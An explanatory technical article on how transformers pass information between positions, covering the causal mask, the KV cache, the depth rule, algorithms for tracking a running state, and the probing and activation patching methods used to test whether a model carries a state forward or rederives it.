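# Testing whether a transformer carries a state forward or rebuilds it at every token

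## How information passes between positions in a transformer

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. These models take in text and predict what comes next. They write by picking the next piece of text, adding it to the input and predicting again.

Good predictions often depend on information that no single word supplies. After "add 2, add 3, add 1, add 4", the total depends on every number so far, and in a story where people keep moving a ball, the ball's location depends on all the moves. A quantity determined by all the input so far is a running state. Researchers can often read a running state from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, at many points in the text. It is harder to find out how the state got to each point. The network may compute the total at one point and use that result at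 later points, which is called carrying the state forward. It may instead add up the original numbers again at every point, which is called rederivation. Experiments that distinguish the two rely on a few facts about which parts of a transformer can influence which others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer takes in text as tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A position is the place of one token in the input, counting from 1. At every position the model holds one vector, a list of numbers. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, works through the equations with GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and whose vectors have 768 numbers each. The vector at position $i$ starts out as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the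 token and one for the position:

$$h_i^{(0)} = \text{token vector}_i + \text{position vector}_i$$

The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, so later layers can still use what an early layer wrote. Researchers call this vector, as it passes through the layers, the residual stream.

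A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, transforms the result at each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention.

### Attention and the causal mask

In layer $l$, every position makes three shorter vectors out of its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. With $\bar h$ for the vector after a normalising step that rescales it, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for matrices that training has fixed,

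$$q_t = W_Q\,\bar h_t^{(l-1)}, \qquad k_i = W_K\,\bar h_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_i = W_V\,\bar h_i^{(l-1)}$$

Position $t$ compares its query with the key of every position $i$ up to and including itself. The better the match, the larger the weight $a_{t,i}$ that it gives to position $i$:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})} \ \text{ for } i \le t, \qquad a_{t,i} = 0 \ \text{ for } i > t$$

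Here $d$ is the length of the key. The weights for one position add up to 1, so what attention returns is a weighted average of values. The layer adds this average to the residual stream and then adds the output of the MLP:

$$u_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad h_t^{(l)} = u_t^{(l)} + \text{MLP}\big(\bar u_t^{(l)}\big)$$

Position $t$ reads from position $i$ when it gives $i$ a substantial weight. The key affects whether the read happens, and the value is the information passed. A layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads; GPT-2-small has 12 per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Many newer models leave out the position vector and instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. After the last layer,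 the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The zero weights for $i > t$ are the causal mask. They let information travel only from left to right, and Pakniyat proves that adding a token to the end of the text therefore changes nothing at any earlier position, in any layer. The proof goes layer by layer. At layer 0, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so the new token leaves the earlier vectors unchanged. In each later layer, the mask gives the new token zero weight at every earlier position, and every other operation works on one position at a time, so if the earlier vectors enter the layer unchanged, they leave it unchanged.

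A position therefore cannot revise its state based on later tokens. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, measured how much this can lower a model's scores. They had three large models reason about long inputs, then gave each model its own reasoning text back for a second attempt, either before the long input or after it. Putting the reasoning first gave the better score in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and metric. On a task that asks for the parents of a node in a long list of graph edges, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was exactly right 29.2% of the time on the first attempt, 43.0% with its reasoning after the list and 81.8% with the same reasoning before it. The last two conditions differed only in order, which fits the causal mask explanation, because the model could use the reasoning while forming its vectors for the list only when the reasoning came first.

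### The KV cache and recomputation

To process a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer. Later text never changes them, so software can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) describe this cache as the state of a recurrent network, an older design that updates a fixed-size memory with each token. The transformer's memory instead grows with each token, gaining a new key and value in every layer. They add that their argument also applies to implementations without a cache.

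The cache contains no information that the residual stream lacks. By the equations above, each key or value is a fixed projection of the residual stream at its own position and layer. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models, which generated the same tokens with and without the cache over 30 steps when always choosing the most probable token. The one exception they report is for keys in layers with a limited attention window, where rebuilding a key also requires the token's position within the window.

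In exact arithmetic, throwing the cache away and recomputing it from the same tokens makes no difference. But computers round, so the order of additions slightly affects the result, and a cache built token by token involves a different order from one filled in a single pass. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, compared the two on 200 difficult science questions with a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. At 16-bit precision, the later text differed in 166 of the 200 cases. The first differing token came a median of 88 tokens after the point where the two caches were meant to agree, and accuracy hardly changed (93 correct answers against 95). At 32-bit precision, starting from the same 200 texts, the later text never differed. Lorup also swapped the complete caches between the two versions. The continuation matched the version the cache came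 from in all 24 divergent cases tested this way, and in all 43 divergent cases on a later version of the model. The evidence comes from one model family on one type of graphics processor, but it clearly places the rounding differences in the cache.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, reached the same conclusion about precision on three other models, where no token changed at 32 bits. Their 16-bit figures are harder to accept. They report that cached and uncached generation gave different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence above 10 between the two output distributions. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain this, because in their own comparison of 16-bit with 32-bit precision, the divergence is only about 0.11 and about 1% of outputs flip. The 30 identical tokens that Qasim and colleagues found are easier to reconcile with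 Lorup's result, since most of his differences appeared after the 30th token.

"Carried forward" and "rederived" describe which intermediate results a computation depends on, not how many times the hardware runs a step. Suppose a model's running total at position 4 depends on its total at position 3. With the cache switched off, the machine recomputes every earlier vector each time it produces a token, but the model still carries the state forward because it computes the total at position 4 from the total at position 3. If position 4 instead uses only what earlier positions hold about their own numbers, the model rederives the total, even when all of those inputs come from a cache.

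The cache contains information that a transformer could use either to rebuild a state at each token or to carry it forward. Keys and values in layer 1 come from $h_i^{(0)}$, which encodes only a token and its position, so attention in layer 1 can retrieve only the raw input. Keys and values in higher layers can also encode results computed at earlier positions.

### The depth rule

The equations also limit how quickly a result can move between positions. For an earlier position $i$ and a later position $t$, the vector at $i$ after layer $k$ can affect the vector at $t$ after layer $m$ only if $k$ is smaller than $m$.

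Layer $m$ computes $h_t^{(m)}$ only from the vectors $h_1^{(m-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(m-1)}$, so $h_i^{(m-1)}$ at an earlier position $i$ can affect it. Each of those vectors depends in the same way on the vectors one layer down, so $h_i^{(m-2)}$ can also affect $h_t^{(m)}$, and so on to the bottom of the stack. But $h_i^{(m)}$ cannot, because the layer computes it in parallel with $h_t^{(m)}$ from the outputs of layer $m-1$. Vectors from layers above $m$ cannot either, because the model computes them later.

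Information in a transformer moves up one layer at a time, and at each layer it can stay at its position or move to any later one. Reading from a token 5,000 places back takes one layer, the same as reading from the previous token. A chain of reads takes at least one layer per read. For example, if position B reads from A, C reads B's result, and D reads C's result, the chain takes at least three layers.

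*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains what this means for a state that each token updates. The state after token $t$ must be at a later layer than the state after token $t-1$, so a long enough sequence runs out of layers. GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, could update a running total strictly token by token for 13 numbers, because the first number is its own total at layer 0 and each layer then allows one more update.

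A state that forms in a deep layer is also unavailable to the lower layers of later positions. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue in which Fred takes the day off, picks up his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said Fred was highly likely to find a cash machine there. In the paper's diagram, the model settles on the river meaning in the sixth layer, so later positions compute their first layers without that information. The layer-by-layer evidence behind the diagram comes from a different model, Gemma 2 9B, so it supports the explanation but does not prove that it holds for this conversation. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this error much less often.

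A transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones by writing it as text. When the model writes "6" as its next token, that token enters at layer 0 of the following position and can be processed by every layer. However, one token out of 50,257 conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas a GPT-2-small vector holds 768 numbers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that written reasoning is the only way for a transformer to pass information back to earlier layers. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that never passes through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 operations at the maximum input length, of which only 340 depend on the length of the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque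 Serial Depth* (2026) restates the central case, in which written reasoning counts as readable, hidden vectors do not, and the depth grows in proportion to the number of layers.

The rule does not apply to some architectures, even when they write nothing. A recurrent or state-space layer passes information from one position to the next within the same layer, so the number of successive updates can grow with the length of the text. Several current systems combine such layers with attention, including Qwen 3.7 Max, which Zou and Tang tested and which uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, but this only adds depth, and the rule still applies to the deeper stack.

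### Four ways to reach a running total

For the input 2, 3, 1, 4, with one number per position, the running totals are 2, 5, 6 and 10. A transformer can compute them in at least four ways that respect the depth rule. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes algorithms for three of them, applied to the harder problem of tracking the order of a set of objects through a series of reshuffles. The tables below show the relevant number at each position after each layer. A real vector would hold more, usually including the position's own input number.

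In a chained update, each position takes the state from the position before it and updates it.

| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

In layer 1, position 2 reads the 2 from position 1 and adds its own 3 to get 5. Position 3 cannot read that 5 until layer 2, and position 4 cannot read position 3's total of 6 until layer 3. Positions 3 and 4 also read in layer 1, but the totals they need do not exist yet. Li and colleagues call this the sequential algorithm. It takes $n-1$ layers to add a list of $n$ numbers.

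A model can also compute the state at one position and have later positions read it there directly. The state is then stored and re-read. Here position 2 is the place of storage:

| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

In layer 2, positions 3 and 4 both read the 5 at position 2. Position 3 adds its own 1. Position 4 adds its own 4 and the 1 it reads from position 3, without using position 3's total of 6. Storage is most natural for a state that stays the same for a while. If the text continued with words instead of numbers, every later position that needed the total could read the 10 from position 4 in one layer, at any distance. Chained updates and stored states are the two forms of carrying a state forward, since in both a later total depends on a representation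 of an earlier one.

Rederivation uses no earlier total. Each position works out the state from what the earlier positions hold about their own tokens:

| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

One layer is enough for addition. Position 4 can attend equally to all four positions to get their average, 2.5, and the MLP can multiply it by 4, the number of positions. The 6 at position 3 and the 10 at position 4 appear in the same layer, so by the depth rule neither can depend on the other. Mozer and colleagues express the general idea as a function that computes the state in a single step from the starting state and all the inputs.

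Not every running state has such a shortcut. For reshuffles of three objects, Li and colleagues describe a parallel algorithm that uses a fixed number of layers, whatever the sequence length. With five or more objects, the problem is among the hardest in a class of problems whose standard solutions need depth that grows with the logarithm of the length.

A partial aggregate is the combined result of one stretch of the input, which later positions combine with others:

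| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

In layer 1 each position adds its own number to that of its left-hand neighbour, so position 3 holds 3 + 1 = 4 and position 4 holds 1 + 4 = 5. In layer 2 each position reaches two places back. Position 3 adds the 2 at position 1 to its 4 and gets 6, and position 4 adds the 5 at position 2 to its own 5 and gets 10. In general, layer $l$ joins the aggregate at position $t$ to the one that sits $2^{l-1}$ places earlier:

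$$s_t^{(l)} = s_{t-2^{l-1}}^{(l-1)} + s_t^{(l-1)}$$

If there is no such earlier position, the value stays the same. The stretch that each position covers doubles with every layer, so the 12 layers of GPT-2-small would be enough for 4,096 numbers, more than its input limit of 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm because it relies on being able to group the steps as (2 + 3) + (1 + 4). Reshuffles can be regrouped in the same way, even though their order matters.

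After layer 1, the 4 at position 3 is the amount that the second and third numbers add to whatever total comes before them, not a running total. For addition, one number is enough to describe this effect. In general, the model may have to store an outcome for every state that could come before, which can take far more space. Zou and Tang work out the worst case for a reader that processes a sequence once and receives the starting state only at the end. With eight possible states, tracking the actual state takes 3 bits, while storing the outcome for every possible starting state takes 24. The gap grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to represent the state.

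Partial aggregates also make it harder to distinguish carrying a state forward from rederiving it. After layer 1, positions 2 and 4 both hold a 5. The 5 at position 4 is the sum of the last two numbers, while the 5 at position 2 covers everything from the start and is therefore also the running total there. Position 4 adds them to get 10, so its total depends on an earlier total. The total at position 3 depends on no earlier total except the trivial one at position 1. Such a model can therefore appear to carry its state forward or not, depending on which pair of positions an experimenter picks.

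Li and colleagues trained models on reshuffling, then replaced activations at earlier positions and looked for the patterns that each algorithm should leave. Across a range of sizes and architectures, the models learned either the associative algorithm or a hybrid, and which one they learned varied between training runs. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step chaining or of a fully parallel solution, even where a transformer could in principle have used one. In the hybrid, the model works out in a few early layers whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, as in the parallel algorithm, and builds the rest of the ordering from partial aggregates. A model can therefore rederive one component of a running state at every position and assemble another from pieces.

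## Why reading a state at every position does not show how it got there

The usual way to look for a running state inside a transformer is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the state from the model's activations. Probes have recovered repeat counts, the contents of boxes, and the board layout in transformers trained on Othello games. A successful probe shows that the vector it reads contains the information, but not where the model got that information. A probe can also miss a state that the model has.

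### How researchers train and score a probe

To probe for a running total, a researcher runs the model on many lists of numbers. At each position the researcher records the residual stream vector $h$ at a chosen layer, together with the true total $z$. A linear probe predicts the total as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector:

$$\hat z = w \cdot h + b$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the squared errors smallest. For a state with a few possible values, such as which of seven boxes holds an object, the probe computes one weighted sum per value and predicts the value with the largest sum. Training the probe does not change the language model.

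A linear probe that reads a vector of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2-small, can fit several hundred examples exactly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore score probes on examples held out from training. For a regression, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0.

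A probe has to beat chance, which depends on how common each answer is. With eight equally common answers, chance is 12.5%. But if an object is missing from a box in 99 texts out of 100, a probe that always answers "missing" scores 99%. Recall and precision reveal this problem. Recall is the share of real cases that the probe finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are right.

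A probe can also do well on held-out data by using features other than the one of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that name the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one each time the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

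$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, defines selectivity the same way and gives the same warning about low values.

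With running states, position is the feature most likely to mislead. Suppose each number in a list is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the probe covers positions 1 to 20. The running total is then roughly 2.5 times the position, and a probe that recovered only the position would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.94. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes take a hidden state from a model's written reasoning and predict whether copying it into another run will recover the answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by identifying where in the reasoning a state came from. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among them. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average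 of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Four mechanisms, one probe score

For the list 2, 3, 1, 4, the model may chain its updates, store a total and re-read it, rederive the total at every position, or combine partial aggregates. In all four cases the last layer holds the running totals 2, 5, 6 and 10, and a probe on that layer reads them perfectly. More data or stricter controls would not distinguish these mechanisms, because they differ in how the model computes the totals. A real model's activation vector may also contain traces of the computation, but a probe for the total does not read them.

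Research on belief states supplies a worked example. Suppose a hidden process produces the text. The process is always in one of a few states that the reader cannot see, and each state favours certain tokens. The best possible predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the belief before a token $x$ arrives, the belief afterwards is

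$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $i,j$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is a chained update, since each belief comes from the belief before it and one new token.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The model never saw the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to the correct belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, using every possible input and all ten positions. The possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle,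 and the regression recovered this pattern from the last layer. It still did so when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

The result showed that the belief was present, but Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the model uses it for updating.

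Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, later worked out how a transformer with a single layer builds these beliefs for the same family of processes. After attention and before the MLP, the vector at position $d$ closely follows the sum

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

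Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The sum starts from the belief held before any token is seen. Each token then adds a correction, calculated as if it were the only token in the text. No term contains an earlier belief. The MLP then adjusts this approximate belief to closely match the correct one.

The theory also predicts the attention weights. In Mess3, a parameter $x$ gives the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states, and each extra step back should multiply a token's weight by $1-3x$. With $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, so a token six places back gets about a twentieth of the weight of the previous token. The weights in the trained model followed this curve. When $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, and one attention head cannot produce the alternating signs because its weights are never negative. In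 that range, models with one head failed to form the full pattern, while models with two heads formed it. The sum matched the activations most closely when the hidden states moderately favoured their own tokens, and less closely outside that range.

Because of the depth rule, the result rests on more than a good fit. In a one-layer model, attention reads only the token and position vectors. The finished belief exists only after that layer's MLP, so no later position can read it. A probe would still find the belief at every position, even though the model cannot compute each belief from the previous one the way the textbook formula does. The four-layer model of Shai and colleagues could have used other routes, so this result does not show how that model reached its beliefs.

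### Readouts that do carry evidence

Probing becomes more informative when the researcher compares layers and list lengths. Each mechanism needs a different number of layers before the last total in a list is correct:

| Numbers in the list | Chained update | Partial aggregates | Rederivation by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 layers | 2 layers | 1 layer |
| 16 | 15 layers | 4 layers | 1 layer |
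| 64 | 63 layers | 6 layers | 1 layer |

Li and colleagues predicted how accurately probes would read the states at each layer in their reshuffling task, depending on how the model computes them. For sequences of length $T$, a probe at layer $l$ should get a fraction $l/T$ of the states right if the model works step by step, and $2^l/T$ if it combines partial aggregates. If the model computes all the states in parallel, probes should score perfectly from some fixed layer onwards, whatever the length.

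The lists must be long enough for these curves to differ. With four numbers, a model that stores the second total and re-reads it has two correct totals after layer 1 and all four after layer 2, just like a model that uses partial aggregates. A probe also finds only the layer at which a state becomes linearly readable, and the model may have computed it earlier in some other form. Probe scores can also rise before the state is complete, because the sum of the last eight numbers predicts the sum of the last ten fairly well.

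In many tasks, the text describes several changing things, such as the contents of several boxes, and asks about only one of them at the end. Because of the causal mask, the question cannot affect any earlier position. If the contents of every box are readable just before the question, the model has worked them out without being told which box matters, but it may have rederived them at that position. If they are nowhere in the activations before the question, the model must assemble its answer after the question arrives, and it cannot have carried a state forward through the text. Showing that the contents are absent would therefore be more informative, but a probe is poorly suited to showing this.

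### Objects in boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such an absence in ordinary pretrained models. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes up to 12 changes in which objects are added, removed or moved between boxes, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". There are 100 possible objects, and a box holds at most three. The study covers Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. The main results are from CodeLlama.

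The researchers trained two main sets of probes on the vector at the final "the". The global probes predict which of the seven boxes each object is in, if any. The local probes predict only whether each object is in the box that the question names. The scores count only objects that the text mentions, since almost all of the 100 objects are absent from any given text. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3, against a chance level of about 0.12, while the local probes came close to 0.9, against a stated chance level of 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. A third set of probes, which detect whether the text has mentioned an object, also did well. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models keep no cumulative record of the boxes and gather information about one box when the question names it.

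The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 overstates the difference. With seven boxes and about one object in each, roughly six out of seven mentioned objects are outside the box in question, so a local probe that always answered "no" would score about 0.86. Recall and precision are a better guide. At the final "the", the local probes in CodeLlama found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of their positive answers were right. The researchers also trained probes at the box number in each operation, to see whether the model had an up-to-date list for that box by then. Accuracy there was almost the same, at 88%, but recall was 29% and precision 13%.

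They then asked whether the model works through the changes one at a time in successive layers at the final token. If it did, the contents of the box after the first change should be readable in earlier layers than the contents after the second. Across texts with different numbers of changes, probes for the earlier states did not peak in earlier layers. They analyzed only texts that the model answered correctly, so failed tracking does not explain the result.

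To find out what the models do instead, they examined the operations separately. For the operation that puts an object into a box, they used path patching, which lets a change travel only along chosen routes, and identified four groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers link the object to the box number. Heads at the question then find the matching box and pass on the object's place in the order of mention, and heads in later layers use that place to copy the object's name into the answer. The models use largely different heads for the early steps of the opening descriptions and the put operations, but they pass on the order with the same form of signal in both.

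Removal works differently. Tang and colleagues compared the model's output with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". With the sentence, the jar ranked lower as an answer relative to the other objects, and somewhat lower even when the question was about a different box. They suspected that the model marks the object as removed, and trained probes to classify every pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes detected a "remove tag" at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence, more accurately at the box number.

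The researchers then deleted the vector's components along the directions the probe uses, so that a linear probe could no longer find the tag. Erasing the tag at the object's name in an early layer made CodeLlama go back to naming the removed object. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even though the probe read the tag better there. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same result. The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object, regardless of the box. The tags also do not accumulate over the text. When the researchers trained probes to read all earlier removals and placements from the current phrase, accuracy was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

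This mechanism causes no errors in the original task, where each object exists only once. It should cause errors when an object is removed from one place but still exists in another, and the researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. In the table, "dropped" is the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out of its answer, and "restored" is the share of those errors that were corrected by erasing the tag at the best layer.

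| Situation | CodeLlama 13B dropped | CodeLlama 13B restored | Llama 3.1 70B dropped | Llama 3.1 70B restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that does not contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

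### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can fail because the state is absent, because the model encodes it in a form that no weighted sum can read, or because the probe is applied in the wrong place. Shai and colleagues studied a second process, in which two random bits precede a third that is 1 if the first two differ. They could not read the belief state linearly from any single layer of their transformer, but they could from all the layers joined together. They also cite a network with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without any linear representation of the belief.

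Two of the probing results in the boxes study are open to objections of this kind. The probes at the box numbers used only the last layer, which the researchers chose because local probes at the final "the" did best there. But the last layer at an earlier position mainly serves to predict the next token, so it is a poor place to look for a record that later positions might read from the middle layers. The global probes also had few examples to learn from. The training set held about 5,000 sentences, and a given object is in a given box in roughly one in a hundred of them, which leaves about 50 examples of each combination for a probe with several thousand inputs. The local probes had about as few positive examples, but their task was easier because the last layer already reflects the model's upcoming prediction of the objects in the box.

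The form of the labels may matter even more. The global probes are trained to identify which box holds a named object, such as the jar. According to the researchers' analysis, the models pass on an object's place in the order of mention before retrieving its name. A record such as "Box 2 holds the third object mentioned" would contain the state, but a probe trained on object names could miss it.

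The probing experiments gave the models the bare text without worked examples, and Llama 3.1 70B may use a different mechanism in the format where it performs well. Without examples, it answered between 26% and 56% of the questions correctly, depending on how many changes affected the box. With two worked examples, it answered between 57% and 91% correctly. CodeLlama managed at most 23% without examples, and Tang and colleagues report that adding them changed some of the signs of how it handles removal.

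The errors are stronger evidence for the conclusion than the probes, though only one of the three situations really tests it. A model that kept a running record of every box but handled removal badly, deleting the object wherever it was, would fail in the first two situations just as CodeLlama does. Erasing the tag would help the model too, because the faulty deletion would never reach the record. But the model would succeed in the third situation, because the later "put" would add the object back after the deletion. CodeLlama fails there in 62% of cases, as one would expect from a model that collects tags at the end and ignores their order.

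Llama 3.1 70B fails in only 1% of these cases, about three texts, so its 50% restoration rate means little. Its success is consistent with a running record, but also with a model that gathers everything at the end and takes order into account. The evidence against a running record is therefore good for CodeLlama. For Llama, the probes also count against a running record, but the most discriminating behavioural test does not. The small models that Li and colleagues trained on reshuffling did combine states across layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that their task discourages this because every operation names its object, so the answer can always be copied from the text.

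### A readable count that does not reach the answer

A probe can also recover a state that the model's answer does not reflect. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often a word appears in a list such as "apple" repeated ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. Venkatesh then trained linear probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt, using 13 prompts with between 3 and 15 repetitions and testing on each prompt in turn. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer onwards, including the layers where the wrong answer formed.

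To see where the wrong answer arose, Venkatesh passed the vector at each layer through the model's final output step and noted which number ranked highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the MLP in layer 14 of 16 changed the top number from 12 to 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the MLP in layer 26 of 28 changed it from 10 to 14. He concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correct count.

The evidence for the 3B model is fairly good. Replacing the output of that MLP with its average from prompts that list different words changed the answer for ten repetitions from 14 to 11, and the answer for nine from 8 to the correct 9. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, the model also gave the right count of 10, and the same MLP pushed away from the wrong answer. The account is weaker for the 1B model. Before the MLP, the leading number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words he checked, so no correct answer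 was in the lead. Switching the MLP off left the answer at 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words and changed it to 16 for longer ones.

The probes may be recovering the length of the prompt instead of a count of apples. In all 13 prompts, the number of repetitions is also the length of the list, so each extra word moves the last token one place further along, and a probe for length would score as well as a probe for the count. Venkatesh's probes also recover the number of words accurately from lists in which every word is different, which is consistent with a length signal. Lists of fixed length with varying numbers of apples among other words would separate the two explanations, because the count would vary while the length stayed the same.

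## Replacing activations at earlier positions

Activation patching can show whether later positions use the information a probe reads, which the probe alone can't show because it doesn't change the model's activations. The researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks how the output changes. With the right pair of inputs, this shows whether a later total depends on an earlier total or only on the numbers themselves.

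### The procedure

Suppose a model has learned to output running totals, and take two lists that differ only in their first number: 2, 3, 1, 4, which adds up to 10, and 5, 3, 1, 4, which adds up to 13. One list serves as the clean input and the other as the corrupted input, although both are ordinary lists with a correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs:

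1. Run the model on the clean input (2, 3, 1, 4) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input (5, 3, 1, 4) and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite chosen activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

The donor run supplies the activations, and the recipient run receives them. If the third run gives 10 instead of 13, the copied activations were enough to restore the clean answer. The researcher usually repeats the third run for every layer and position and plots the results as a grid.

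The usual score compares the two candidate answers. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. If each answer is one token, the logit difference (LD) and its normalised form (NLD) are

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(10) - \text{logit}(13), \qquad \text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

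If the logit difference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the correct answer because the probability can miss components that push the answer down.

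They also compared two ways of corrupting the input. One adds random noise to the vectors of the important words, and the other swaps in a similar word. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped word. They give tentative evidence that noise puts the model into states that do not occur with normal text, and recommend swapping words.

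### Restoring and corrupting

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the clean answer, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary to keep it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two small circuits to show that these tests can give different results.

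Suppose a component C gives the right output if either A or B does. This could describe a model that stores a total and can also recompute it. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still works, while restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If C instead needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring either one alone doesn't bring it back. A researcher who only corrupts or only restores activations can therefore miss a stored state that the model uses.

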